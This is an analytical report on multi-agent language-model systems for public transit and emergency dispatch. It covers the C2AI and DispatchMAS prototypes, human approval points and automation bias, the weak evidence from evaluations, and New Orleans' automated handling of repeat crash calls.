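# Multi-agent AI systems in public transit and emergency dispatch: coordination, human oversight and risk

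## What multi-agent AI systems are and how transit and dispatch centres work

A multi-agent AI system consists of several programs, each built on a language model, that divide a job and exchange messages as they work. The best-known examples write software or search the web. Researchers and companies now propose similar systems for city services, including public transport and emergency lines such as 911, 999 and 112. Both services run from control rooms where a small staff watches screens, talks to drivers or callers, and decides where vehicles go next. A good part of this work is reading, listening and passing on information, and language models can do much of it. Staff must also decide, under time pressure and with poor information, who has to wait.

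### Language models, tools and agents

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Further training makes it follow instructions and hold a conversation. On its own, it only produces text. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) surveys how developers build software around large language models (LLMs). It starts from this text-only limit and explains how tools extend what a model can do.

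A tool is a function in other software, such as a database lookup, a route calculation or a command that sends a text message. The model writes a request, for example for the current position of bus 412, and the program around the model runs the lookup and puts the result into the model's next input. That program also holds the passwords, so the harm a system can do depends heavily on which tools it has. A faulty system that can only read vehicle positions can mislead a dispatcher, while one that can also reassign vehicles can send an ambulance to the wrong street.

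In this report, an agent is a program built on a language model that pursues a task over several steps and can use tools. It typically runs in a loop in which the model produces a next step, calls a tool, takes in the result, and repeats until its output indicates that the task is complete. Other definitions differ. Weber applies the word to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process, and uses "workflow" where ordinary code fixes the path in advance. In a city's tender, "agent" could refer to either kind of system.

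A multi-agent system is several agents with different roles that exchange messages or share data to do one job. The OECD post *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses "agentic AI" in roughly this sense, to mean coordinated agents that break down tasks and pursue complex goals over longer periods with little supervision. According to Weber, an agent's identity comes mainly from its written instructions, and developers can in principle swap the underlying model. A "transport planner" and a "safety reviewer" may therefore be the same model with different instructions.

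### Three ways to arrange several agents

In a pipeline, agents work in a fixed order, and each takes the previous one's output as its input. For example, when a station worker phones to report a broken lift, one agent turns the recording into a short report, a second picks out the station and lift number, and a third drafts the notice for passengers. Each step ends in a handover, in which information or control passes from one agent to another, or between an agent and a person. Anthropic recommends this design for jobs that split cleanly into known steps, and suggests using ordinary code to run checks between steps. Here, a simple check could look up whether the station has a lift with that number. Without a check, a station name misheard in the first step could appear in the notice sent to passengers' phones.

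Other jobs cannot be divided into tasks in advance. When a burst water main closes a street, for example, the necessary tasks depend on which street it is. For such jobs, developers use an orchestrator, an agent or program that assigns tasks to the other agents and collects their results. It might have one specialist agent find the bus routes that use the street, another look for detours with enough clearance for a bus, and a third draft the announcements. If the second agent finds no detour for one route, the orchestrator can create a new task, such as working out where that route should end for the day.

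Agents can also work as peers, with no agent in charge. For example, each bus route that meets at an interchange could have its own agent. The agent for route 5 posts a message that its last bus will arrive six minutes late. The agent for route 9 replies that its last bus can wait four minutes, and the two exchange messages until they agree on a plan or run out of time. Weber lists shared message boards, voting and auctions as ways to reach agreement. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of these systems, describes the peer arrangement as scalable and robust because each agent decides locally where to send information and no central controller can become a bottleneck.

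That advantage looks doubtful for a dispatch centre. According to *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026), which classifies agents for medical use, a central controller can become a single point of failure and slow the system down, but it keeps the system consistent and gives people a clear place to intervene. Looser arrangements are more flexible but may be less reliable where safety is at stake. If two peer agents each act as though the other has sent an ambulance, none may be sent, which is worse than a delay caused by a slow central controller. Developers also seem to prefer central designs, which Weber found to be the most frequent in 2025 in a collection of published case studies from one software platform. In practice the arrangements are also nested, so a specialist agent under a central controller may itself be a pipeline. Anthropic advises against adding any of these arrangements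 until a simpler program has fallen short, because agents cost more, take longer and can compound each other's errors.

### The software already in the control room

Transit and ambulance services have automated parts of their work for decades, mostly with optimisation software. A planner specifies what the program may vary (which bus runs which trip), which rules it must follow (every trip covered, no bus in two places at once) and what it should minimise, usually cost. The program then searches for the best combination, or one close to it. Any errors in the finished schedule come from the planner's inputs, such as an outdated running time or a missing rule.

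Ambulance planners can estimate the chance that a district has a free ambulance nearby. If each ambulance is busy a fraction *p* of the time, independently of the others, and *k* ambulances are close enough to reach the district quickly, the chance that at least one is free is 1 − *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.4, one ambulance gives 60 percent, two give 84 percent and three give about 94 percent. The second adds 24 points and the third fewer than ten, so a program that maximizes the total of these chances across all districts will often move the third ambulance elsewhere. The independence assumption fails when something like an icy night keeps all three busy at once.

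The word "agent" is older than language models. *MALBO* (2025), a paper on choosing models for agent teams, repeats the classical definition of a multi-agent system as a group of interacting agents, each with only a local view of the system, that together solve problems too hard for one. Traffic signals are the standard urban case. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (Han, Ning and colleagues, 2025) traces signal control from rule-based systems in the 1980s to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward, such as shorter queues. In some of these systems, every junction is an agent and neighbouring junctions exchange data. Each agent chooses from a short list of signal phases and takes in only numbers, so it cannot read text such as a police bulletin about a marathon.

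Han and colleagues find that these learned controllers transfer badly to new settings and cope poorly with unexpected events, and they present language models as the more adaptable successor. Their survey aims to found a research field, so it is likely to be somewhat optimistic. A more modest idea is to keep the old software and let an agent operate it. *Generative artificial intelligence-powered multi-agent paradigm for smart urban mobility* (2025) proposes that language-model agents interpret a question, retrieval agents fetch documents, and simulations or optimisation services do the computing. This leaves the calculations to programs that do them well, but the agent may still give those programs the wrong problem.

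### From a route plan to a bus on the street

Before a bus timetable is drawn up, people rather than software decide which streets a route serves, how late it runs and how much money is available. The US National Academies' *Managing the Transit Scheduling Workforce* (2019) divides the scheduling that follows into five steps: generating trips, assigning vehicles, splitting the vehicles' work into driver shifts, grouping the shifts into weekly rosters, and checking the result.

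A trip is one journey in one direction. To generate trips, the scheduler needs the end-to-end running time and the headway, which is the time between successive vehicles on the same route. Vehicle-location records show how long the journey took on each of the past hundred Tuesdays, but someone must still judge how much time to allow. Allowing more time means fewer late buses, but the agency then pays for buses to stand still more often.

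Those numbers determine how many buses a route needs, and a small change to the route can require another bus. The National Academies' *Inputs to the Scheduling Process*, a chapter of a manual for schedulers, describes a route that takes 54 minutes each way, with a bus every hour. The round trip takes 108 minutes, so two buses can run the service with 12 minutes left for rest and recovery at the ends. If a planner proposes an extension that adds seven minutes each way, the round trip grows to 122 minutes, which no longer fits into two hours, and the route needs a third bus. The round trip is 13 percent longer but requires 50 percent more buses. A program can calculate this instantly, but people who answer to the public should decide whether the extension is worth another bus.

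The next step links trips into blocks. A block is everything one vehicle does between leaving the garage and returning to it. Mertens, Wolbeck and colleagues (2023), in *An overview of optimization approaches for scheduling and rostering resources*, explain that with a single garage and identical buses, known methods find the cheapest solution efficiently. With several garages the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Better modelling has helped a great deal, and one way of representing the network of possible connections needs only 1 to 3 percent as many links as the older way without losing any solutions.

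Drivers cannot work as long as buses can, so the scheduler cuts the blocks into shifts at points where one driver can relieve another. The labour agreement sets the maximum hours and the breaks, and software can enforce both. Agencies also have preferences that no contract contains. The National Academies manual mentions an agency that might avoid changing drivers on the street after 7 p.m. Someone who has worked there for years will know that rule, but software will follow it only if someone enters it. Rostering then combines the shifts into weekly work for named drivers. This leads to arguments about fairness, because a roster that minimises cost can make the same people work every Sunday.

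Doing these steps one after another has a known weakness. Mertens and colleagues explain that moving one departure slightly might save a whole bus, but the timetable is already fixed by the time the program assigns vehicles. For two decades, research on integrated optimisation has tried to remove this weakness by solving two or three steps together. Using separate agents for the timetable, vehicles and drivers would bring it back, unless the later agents can send the timetable back for changes.

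In 2019 the National Academies found no tool that took in all the inputs and produced a usable schedule without human intervention. *Fixed vs incremental running time*, an opinion piece in the trade magazine Mass Transit, goes further, arguing that judgement comes first and software merely records it. Schedulers wrote or informed much of this literature, and the 2019 finding predates the current language models. But the tools fell short because a lot of what a scheduler needs exists only in people's heads, and that is still true.

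Live control begins when the bus leaves the garage. A late bus has more passengers to pick up at each stop, so it takes longer to load and falls further behind, while the bus after it has fewer and catches up. On frequent routes, controllers can respond by managing headways, the time between buses, rather than keeping each bus to its timetable. TransitCenter (2020), a US transit foundation, says this could improve reliability. The usual remedies are holding a bus at a stop, limiting boarding, and short-turning, which means turning a bus back before the end of its route to restore service elsewhere. Holding was the most common of these in a National Academies survey of agencies.

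It is easy to calculate how long to hold a bus. If it is 4 minutes behind the bus in front and 16 minutes ahead of the one behind, holding it for 6 minutes makes both gaps 10 minutes. But the controller also has to consider the forty people on board who will wait those 6 minutes, some of whom have a train to catch. A short turn is harder on passengers because they have to get off the bus. The controller can't decide from the gaps alone whether to do that in heavy rain at a stop without a shelter.

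### From a ringing phone to a crew on the scene

Emergency dispatch centres make a similar chain of decisions in minutes. The call-taker questions the caller, and the dispatcher assigns and directs vehicles and crews, though in some centres one person does both jobs. Both roles use the same computer-aided dispatch software, in which the centre logs incidents and assigns vehicles to them.

The call-taker first establishes the location so that help can still set out if the line goes dead. Most mobile phones send an estimate of their position, which the software puts on a map. This only takes calculation, but the call-taker has to talk to a caller on a motorway to work out that they are standing on the opposite carriageway.

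The call-taker then asks what has happened. Many centres use a scripted protocol in which each answer selects the next question, until the sequence ends in a code for the type and urgency of the incident. The hard part is interpreting the caller's answers, since the code follows from them by lookup. A woman whose husband has collapsed may report that he is breathing because he gasps every few seconds. Such gasps are a common sign of cardiac arrest, so a trained call-taker will ask her to say "now" at each breath and count the seconds between. A caller who gives strangely short answers may be unable to speak freely because an attacker is in the room.

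The code sets a call's priority, and the threshold for the highest priority reflects a policy choice about errors. With a low threshold, ambulances rush to minor cases and fewer remain for serious ones. A higher threshold leads to more missed emergencies, which are real emergencies that the system treats as routine. A computer can estimate both error rates from past calls, but people must decide how many wasted journeys are acceptable to avoid missing one cardiac arrest.

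The dispatcher often picks a vehicle while the caller is still on the line. Software ranks the free vehicles by driving time and equipment. The ranking is usually good, but the dispatcher looks for reasons to depart from it. A vehicle's position on the screen may be several minutes old, or the nearest ambulance may be the last one in its district. Sending that ambulance would leave the district without cover, so someone has to weigh the current patient's needs against the possibility that another patient there will need it.

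The record keeps changing after the crew sets off. Four more people phone about a crash, and the call-taker must decide whether the fourth is describing the same crash or another one 300 metres further on. A patient stops breathing and the priority rises. A closer ambulance becomes free and the dispatcher diverts it. The crew arrives, asks for the police, leaves for hospital and then reports itself available. Staff pass all of these updates to each other through one shared record, so a wrong entry misleads everyone who relies on it.

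### Four degrees of delegation

A bad vehicle block is usually caught in checking weeks before the bus leaves the garage, whereas a bad ambulance assignment takes effect as soon as the crew reads it. The step at which a person gets involved therefore matters at least as much as the task. Four degrees of human involvement cover most of the possibilities.

| Degree | A bus running late | An emergency call |
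|---|---|---|
| The system informs | It shows the delay; the controller works out a response | It shows a transcript and the address on a map |
| The system proposes | It suggests a short turn; the controller radios the driver or does something else | It suggests an ambulance; the dispatcher makes the assignment |
| The system acts after approval | It prepares the instruction and sends it when the controller accepts | It prepares the assignment and enters it when the dispatcher accepts |
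| The system acts and reports | It instructs the driver and informs the controller | It assigns the ambulance and informs the dispatcher |

Each action has its own degree, so one system could post delay notices without asking anyone and still wait for approval before it turns a bus around. Weber found that commercial products have been moving down this table. Products sold as "copilots" mostly carried out single steps that the user confirmed. The newer ones, which the same vendors sell as "agents", plan and carry out many steps, and the user sees only the outcome. Some automated workflows stop for a human check only when a confidence score falls below a threshold, which does not protect against errors made with high confidence.

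Requiring a person to approve the system's proposals keeps that person in charge only if they would notice a bad proposal and have time to reject it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems because the machine raised no alarm. A dispatcher who has accepted two hundred correct proposals in a shift has little reason to examine the next one closely and may have only five seconds to do so.

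### Where cities stand in late 2026

Cities have more plans than working systems. The systems in use mostly answer non-emergency calls or analyse data, and the larger designs, in which agents would coordinate vehicles and crews, are prototypes or announcements. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard overview of its work with local governments, presents its "Agentic City" as a proposal and a vision. The business news site PYMNTS reports that Boston's chief information officer uses an agent to analyse city data. It also cites a World Economic Forum framework that rates half of 70 government functions as ready for agents now. The most ready are appointments, document checks and public information, none of which resembles sending an ambulance.

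Safeguards seem to lag behind plans to use agents. According to the same report, more than half of US federal agencies are planning pilots with agents, but fewer than a third have an oversight framework and fewer than a third have a documented procedure for shutting an agent off. These figures are second-hand and cover only federal agencies, so they are a rough guide to the safeguards a bus operator or dispatch centre would have.

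## Teams of agents for emergency response: a command-centre prototype and a simulated call study

Most announcements about agents in emergency response describe a goal but not the design. Leidos, a US contractor that builds systems for government agencies, and the chip maker NVIDIA have published more detail about the prototype C2AI (command-and-control AI), enough to follow one incident from the first phone call to the fire engines. They have not published any results. DispatchMAS, a university experiment, has results from four physicians who rated its 100 simulated emergency calls, but it covers only the call and what the dispatcher does during it.

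### A gas explosion, agent by agent

Leidos' press release *Agentic AI Aims to Cut Down Emergency Response Time When Disasters Strike* (2025) describes how C2AI would respond to an imagined explosion in an underground gas pipeline. Human call-takers still answer the flood of 911 calls. One agent transcribes the calls and listens to the crews' radio traffic. An orchestrator passes the transcripts to another agent, which turns them into incident reports with the location, the number of injured people and how badly they are hurt. The call-takers see these reports in a chat window. This would spare them from having to compile and relay the information by hand while talking to frightened people.

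Meanwhile, other agents monitor the city's cameras using vision-language models, which take in images and produce text. They flag smoke, structural damage and crashes, and colour-code each alert by severity. In the scenario, one agent reports a collapsed building with a large hole in its side, no visible fire and nobody in apparent distress.

A planning agent combines all this with updates on the injured and on which vehicles are free. It looks up the relevant procedures, the agency's own or those of FEMA, the US federal disaster agency, and drafts a response. Because it retrieves these documents as it works, an agency can change a procedure by replacing the document, without retraining a model. When embers appear on camera, the planning agent adds a fire engine and prompts the incident commander, the official in charge of the response, to "Affirm plan or provide input for revision." The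 commander expects the fire to grow and orders another engine and a ladder truck. Moments later, flames are visible on five floors. Dispatchers for police, fire and ambulance services receive the approved plan, and crews on the road follow developments on the Team Awareness Kit (TAK), a map and chat application that many of them already use.

NVIDIA's *Leidos Uses AI Agents to Cut Response Times and Boost Coordination*, a customer story about the same system, describes a somewhat different division of labour. It lists agents for video, victim records, resource management, response planning, vehicle dispatch and conversation with the commander. In Leidos' scenario, the planning agent tracks the vehicles itself, and there is no dispatch agent.

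### What the commander approves, and on what basis

The commander's acceptance of the plan is the only approval in the scenario. If the commander had accepted the draft unchanged, one fire engine would have gone to a building that soon burned on five floors. Leidos presents the scenario as people and software working well together, and may be right, but the commander is experienced and attentive, and has only one plan to consider.

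Camera alerts pass through fewer checks than orders. They go straight to the screens in the operations centre and to the firefighters' devices, without anyone having to accept them first. This saves time, but a wrong description can do as much harm as a wrong order. A street camera cannot show people trapped on the fourth floor, so a crew that reads that nobody appears to be in distress could assume the building is empty.

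NVIDIA is less specific about approval. It says that agents can begin to mobilise response teams through TAK, but not whether the commander must agree first. An agency that wanted to buy the system would have to settle this, and what happens when the commander is too busy to answer.

According to NVIDIA, the commander works through a single interactive agent, which draws on the combined data and directs the other agents. Corey Hendricks, a chief engineer at Leidos, points out that staff in an operations centre watch seven or eight screens at once, and a single conversation with an agent is easier to follow.

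However, the commander can't easily notice what the agent leaves out. Suppose two callers report a smell of gas a kilometre from the explosion, and the reporting agent files both calls under the main incident. The commander sees the number of calls rise from 60 to 62 and has no reason to ask about a second leak. Requiring the commander's approval doesn't catch this kind of error, because the commander compares the plan with a picture of the incident that the same agents produced. If a transcription error changes fifteen injured people to fifty, the report and the plan will both contain the wrong number and look consistent.

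Leidos' version is better in this respect because the camera alerts also reach the commander's screens directly. Access to the original recordings would help too, but few commanders will have time to listen to them during a disaster. It might be more realistic to have a supervisor in the 911 centre follow the raw calls and interrupt when the summary is wrong.

### A prototype built on invented emergencies

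Leidos developed C2AI with synthetic material. Its team created artificial exchanges between 911 call-takers and callers, and used Unreal Engine, a video-game engine, to build a virtual command centre, car accidents and storm-damaged buildings. This is a sensible way to start because real 911 recordings contain private medical details and real emergencies can't be scheduled for testing. Synthetic material is enough to test whether the agents exchange messages correctly and whether the displays work, but it is much less useful for measuring how often the transcription agent makes mistakes transcribing someone who is shouting over an alarm.

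The incident report depends on accurate transcription. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews 18 peer-reviewed studies, two of which measure the word error rate. This is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In a study of past emergency calls, the best of three speech recognisers had an error rate of 42 percent. In a study of simulated calls, the best result was 16 percent, after the developers had trained the recogniser on similar calls. The two studies used different data and models, so simulation may explain only part of the gap. C2AI uses a more recent recogniser that probably does better, but neither company gives an error rate for it on emergency calls.

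Neither company appears to have published a field trial or any other measurement of C2AI. NVIDIA credits the agents with cutting response times in the title of its customer story, in which Hendricks also claims that the collaboration "has revolutionized emergency response". But Leidos said in a November 2025 release that the companies were still working towards operational use. The 70,000 users mentioned in that release are users of TAK, not C2AI. The companies also give different dates for the start of their work, 2024 according to NVIDIA and 2025 according to Leidos. On this evidence, C2AI is a demonstration with a plausible design, and how well it would work in a real emergency is unknown.

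### Two language models on one phone line

The university experiment covers a much smaller part of the problem and tests it more openly. *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) puts a language model at each end of a simulated emergency call. The preprint appeared in October 2025, and a fuller, peer-reviewed version (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) followed in March.

The caller agent starts from a patient. The team selected 50 anonymised records of adult emergency admissions from MIMIC-III, a large research database of hospital patients. A language model turns each record into a short scene with a setting, a time of day and visible symptoms. It then plays one of six kinds of caller:

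- the patient
- a bystander
- a relative or friend
- several callers at once, who may contradict each other
- someone who may have caused the emergency
- a person with limited command of the language

The team used two kinds of caller for each patient, for a total of 100 calls. The caller agent works from the scene rather than the medical record, so it has to describe what a layperson would notice.

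The dispatcher agent acts as both call-taker and dispatcher. It has a reference collection covering 32 types of complaint, drawn mainly from the US national training curriculum for emergency medical dispatch. Before each of the agent's turns, the program updates a summary of the call, and a classifier assigns the call one of the 32 complaint types, or the label "Lack of Information" if the caller has not yet said enough. The program then adds the questions and instructions for that complaint to the model's input. The model uses this input to write a single question or instruction.

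For example, a man might report that his mother is confused. Confusion fits many complaints, so the classifier returns "Lack of Information" and the agent asks another question. When he adds that one side of her face is drooping, the classifier can switch to stroke, and the model receives the stroke protocol for its next turn, which keeps the input short and relevant.

If the classifier picks the wrong complaint, the model receives instructions for the wrong illness. The program classifies the call again at every turn, so it can correct the mistake. Still, when Li and colleagues examined failed calls, they found cases of "premature misclassification" and of "question overload", in which the agent asked too many questions.

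In every category, fixed rules require the agent to deal with immediate dangers first, forbid it to offer diagnoses, and make it end the call with a safety reminder, such as advice to call again if things change. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A current model would probably produce better conversations, but most of the experiment's limits come from how the team set up the test.

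### What the physicians' ratings measure

Four physicians with emergency training read the transcripts and filled in a questionnaire. By their ratings, the dispatcher agent contacted the correct other services in 94 percent of calls, gave advice in 91 percent and told the caller to call back if necessary in 97 percent. They rated most of the advice helpful. They were less satisfied with the number of questions, which they rated merely acceptable in 37 percent of calls.

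The three headline figures measure less than they seem to. The fixed rules required a safety reminder at the end of every call, so the 97 percent mostly shows how often the model followed that instruction. Each complaint's protocol lists the outside services that it may require, so an agent that has identified the complaint can largely read the answer from the list. That is a sensible way to build a dispatch system, but it means that the 94 percent isn't evidence of judgement. For the 91 percent, the physicians answered whether the agent had given advice, not whether the advice was right. Lee and colleagues cite the figure as "appropriate advice", which is a stronger claim than the question supports.

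The sample is also small for a task in which rare errors can kill. With 94 successes in 100 calls, the true rate could plausibly be between about 88 and 97 percent. Only 8 of the 50 patients had a condition the team classed as life-critical, which gives 16 calls. Even a perfect score on those would be weak evidence, because an agent that mishandled one such call in six would still handle all 16 correctly about 5 percent of the time, since (5/6)^16 ≈ 0.05.

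All four physicians rated the same 20 calls so that the team could check whether they agreed. The measure was Gwet's AC1, which corrects for agreement by chance:

AC1 = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

Here *A* is the share of cases on which raters agree and *C* is the share expected by chance. For a yes-or-no question, *C* = 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of "yes" answers. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The physicians' agreement was above 0.70 on every item, which counts as substantial.

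AC1 can be high even when raters disagree about nearly every failure. Suppose two physicians each pass 94 of 100 calls and give the same answer on 90. Then *C* is about 0.11 and AC1 is about 0.89. They must both have passed 89 calls, both failed one, and disagreed about the other 10. Of the 11 calls that at least one physician failed, both failed only one. Cohen's kappa, an older measure of agreement, would be about 0.11 for the same ratings. There is a good case for AC1, because kappa gives odd results when nearly all the answers are the same. But the failures matter most in emergency dispatch, and a high AC1 does not show that physicians can agree on what a failure is.

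There is some sign that these physicians could not. Their answers differed significantly on whether the agent had contacted the correct services (χ² = 16.0, *p* = 0.001), the item behind the 94 percent figure. They also differed on whether the agent's questions were relevant. Li and colleagues traced that difference mainly to one physician who rated more strictly than another, but they offer no such explanation for the disagreement about services.

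### What the simulated calls leave out

The simulated callers and the system answering them both ran on GPT-4o. A caller played by GPT-4o probably answers the question it is asked, in words that GPT-4o handles well, and real callers often do neither. The team also excluded some awkward scenarios, including callers who incriminate themselves. Every call came from the same address, 123 Main Street. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this removes a frequent cause of delay, callers who are unsure where they are.

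The team did try to make some calls harder. In one test, the caller agent wrote short, ungrammatical English and sometimes misunderstood questions. With 40 calls in each group, the ratings did not differ significantly from those for fluent callers. This is weak evidence about how the system would handle a caller who speaks only Vietnamese, since no call involved another language or an interpreter. In a different test, some callers resisted the agent's questions, which lowered the ratings for handling the conversation more than any other difficulty the team introduced. The team also found that asking one question at a time worked better than bundling several together, which a dispatch centre could follow up with real call-takers.

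The team calculated the agent's reported response times from the transcripts instead of measuring them. The times were 1.8 seconds per turn in life-critical calls and up to 2.4 seconds in others, and the difference reflects the agent's shorter replies in urgent cases. The team also did not measure how often the agent made things up or compare it with GPT-4o without the protocols, so the benefit of retrieving protocol text is an assumption.

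The experiment did little to test whether several agents could run a response together, as C2AI is supposed to do, and this is its most important gap. When the dispatcher agent contacted the police or the fire service, another language model invented the reply to keep the conversation going. No real dispatcher or vehicle took part. These mock replies do not test the decisions that a real centre may face, such as whether an ambulance crew should wait outside a house where a man has a knife when the police have no car free for twenty minutes. If a city put DispatchMAS into service, a member of the public would replace the caller agent, leaving one dispatcher agent with a list of services to contact.

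Li and colleagues made more cautious claims in the journal version than in the 2025 preprint. The preprint said that their findings support using the system to train dispatchers and that the work outlines a way to integrate agents safely into emergency response. The journal article describes the system as a platform for simulation and analysis, and says any further step depends on trials with real calls. The main ratings did not change between versions, and the later conclusion fits them better. Training may be the most promising use. The same article mentions an earlier system, Sim911, in which a language model plays the caller but a human trainee answers.

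### Studies closer to real dispatch work

*ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system and includes the baseline comparison that DispatchMAS lacks. The system is for telephone triage, in which a nurse decides whether a caller needs an ambulance, an emergency department, an appointment or care at home. Its language model selects one of the guidelines that nurses already use and works through the guideline's questions, instead of making the decision freely. The system was 95 percent accurate, against 47 percent for a language model without the guidelines. Across the full dataset, the baseline models recommended more urgent care than necessary in up to 44 percent of cases. An ambulance service that relied on such a model could run short of ambulances.

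This supports the idea behind DispatchMAS, that a model should follow a protocol instead of relying on its general training. But ALLMTS works from brief written notes, so someone has already listened to the caller and picked out what matters. Several of its developers work for the company Vstorm, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

Reviewing calls after they end is less risky, and a dispatch centre in Nashville has already used a language model to help with it. *LogiDebrief* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2025) combines a model with signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must happen and when. A rule might require the call-taker to confirm the address before giving medical instructions. The centre used the system to help review 1,701 real calls, reportedly saving 311.85 hours. That is exactly 11 minutes per call, so the total looks like a standard estimate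 multiplied by the number of calls, not a timed result. Call review still seems a sound choice of task, because a supervisor can correct a wrong review the next day.

During a live call, a more accurate program does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Lee and colleagues found only two randomised trials, both of older kinds of machine learning. In one, software listened to calls and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a possible cardiac arrest. Alone, the software detected 85 percent of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5 percent under usual dispatch. Yet dispatchers who received the alerts recognised 93.1 percent, against 90.5 percent for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The alerts did not make dispatchers faster either. Fewer than one alert in five was correct, so dispatchers may have learned to discount them, although the trial does not show that this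 was the cause. In the other trial, staff were somewhat better with software at choosing which patient should get an ambulance first when there were too few ambulances, with 68.3 percent correct against 62.5 percent, but Lee and colleagues judged that trial to have a high risk of bias.

A later analysis of the cardiac-arrest software's errors found that it often missed cardiac arrests when callers reported normal breathing, described symptoms misleadingly or had trouble with the language. Human call-takers struggle with the same calls, so the software may be less useful as a second opinion than it would be if it failed on different ones.

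Of the 18 studies in the review by Lee and colleagues, only two used language models. One was DispatchMAS, and the other tested GPT-4o Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on written scenarios. It agreed with paramedics on 76.5 percent of them, and on 93.8 percent of those where the paramedics were unanimous. The model therefore did well on cases that the professionals found clear, where a dispatcher needs the least help. The review left out preprints and conference papers, where much computer science appears, so more work exists than its count suggests. Still, the peer-reviewed evidence for language models in medical dispatch is limited to written scenarios and simulated calls.

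Cities can't count on suppliers to fill this gap. *LLMs in the Real World* (July 2026) reports on a visit to the 911 centre of a city of 900,000 people, which uses automatic translation for text messages. The staff in charge of the tool had received no evaluation data from their software provider, even though translation is much simpler to evaluate than a team of agents.

### What governments have announced

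The United Arab Emirates' new Federal Authority for Ambulance and Civil Defence is changing its operations to use "agentic AI" and hopes to reduce fires and casualties, its director general, Major General Jassim Mohammed Al Marzooqi, told Gulf News. Every civil defence directorate will have an "AI ambassador" who looks for good uses of agents, tests them and shares the results.

The projects shown at the authority's forum were more conventional. One is a drone that maps a burning building before firefighters go in, and another is a wristband that warns of heat stress and heart trouble. The third is a set of small drones and rovers that search collapsed buildings and relay each other's signals when communications fail. The drones and rovers form a multi-agent system in the classical sense, but nothing in the description involves language models that plan a response or send out crews. A senior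 Dubai official said the tools must go through further evaluation and a pilot before real use.

Abu Dhabi's emergency and crisis management centre gives more detail. In Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi deploys AI-Driven drones as first responders to emergencies and disasters*, Shaikha Khamis Al Azeezi, a director at the centre, describes a platform called AIN with agents for business continuity, risk assessment, operations and exercises. The centre's own employees built the first version. Al Azeezi also mentions an agent platform for auditing hospitals' readiness. Most of this is preparation and office work. The operations agent could be closer to dispatch, but she does not explain what it does or which decisions it can make.

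Under a separate agreement, Abu Dhabi's civil defence authority will explore predictive dispatch and vehicle routing with Presight, a local AI company, according to Computer Weekly's *Presight and Abu Dhabi Civil Defence build AI-driven public safety platform*. Both are prediction and optimisation problems that older software can handle, and the article does not describe either as a job for agents. None of these plans sets out which agent would propose sending a crew and who would have to approve it, both of which C2AI's developers at least sketched.

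## AI that answers calls in emergency communications centres

The systems that already talk to the public are much simpler than Leidos' prototype or the Gulf governments' plans. Each one answers a narrow range of calls and passes the caller to a person when it can't help. Most work only on non-emergency lines, which people call to report a noisy party or ask for a copy of a police report, but one in New Orleans also answers some 911 calls.

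### The 200-metre rule in New Orleans

Karl Fasold directs the Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which runs New Orleans's 911 line and its 311 line for city services. In Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*, he says a car crash in the city typically brings in 20 or more 911 calls. Call-takers can't tell what a waiting call is about, so at rush hour someone calling about a heart attack may wait behind a dozen drivers reporting the same crash. Fasold also estimates that the agency is about 40 percent below full staffing, according to Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*, which the magazine took from a local newspaper.

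Since autumn 2023, software from Carbyne has answered some of the repeat calls. According to OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), it does so only when every call-taker is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that the centre has already alerted responders to. The software can check the distance because it has access to the live crashes in the computer-aided dispatch system. Fasold says a person still answers 90 percent of the time.

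When both conditions hold, an automated voice tells the caller they have reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether they are calling about the accident at a particular location. If the caller says "yes", in any language, the voice says 911 knows about the crash. It asks callers to stay on the line if they were involved or have something to add, and tells everyone else they may hang up. Any answer other than "yes" sends the call back to the queue for a person.

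The agency told Fox News that the system can't end a call, send responders or decide how urgent a call is, and that calls it can't understand also go to a person. It also said the system is not a large language model. The system is closer to a phone menu with speech recognition than to the "AI agent" described in news reports, and much of its safety comes from its limited abilities.

Almost all of the remaining risk comes from callers who say "yes" by mistake, because they may hang up without reporting an emergency that nobody else has noticed. Callers who say "no" by mistake wait in the queue, as they would have done without the machine. The centre normally tries to call back people who hang up before anyone answers. But Fasold told Audacy that a call no longer counts as abandoned once the caller has confirmed the crash, so staff don't have to call back. This saves time when the caller was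 right, but it removes a second chance to discover a mistake.

### How many calls, and how many errors

IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls* cites agency figures showing that the system handles 15 to 18 of every 20 calls about a crash. The vendor's case study, Carbyne's *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls*, puts the number at six out of 20. Both could be right if the agency counts every call the voice answers and Carbyne counts only those that never reach a person, or if the system has improved since the case study. Neither source explains how it counted the calls.

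The estimates of time saved are also hard to reconcile. Fasold estimates at least two hours of call-taker time a day in Government Technology, and roughly an hour per dispatcher per day in IBTimes UK. Carbyne reports more than 3,500 "events" in 90 days, or about 39 a day. It says that six automated calls save up to 16 minutes, which is 2 minutes 40 seconds each. If all 39 ended without reaching a person, the system would save about an hour and three quarters a day. If only 30 percent did, as Carbyne's headline suggests, it would save about half an hour. The system may well handle more calls now, but on Carbyne's numbers even the agency's lower estimate looks high.

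The claim about accuracy is harder to assess. Jay Vise, the agency's spokesman, said that staff audited every call during the trial phase and that "100 percent were processed properly". IBTimes UK notes that the agency did not explain what this meant. The agency was a little more specific with Fox News, saying that staff reviewed every call the system handled in its first three months and found no false positives or false negatives.

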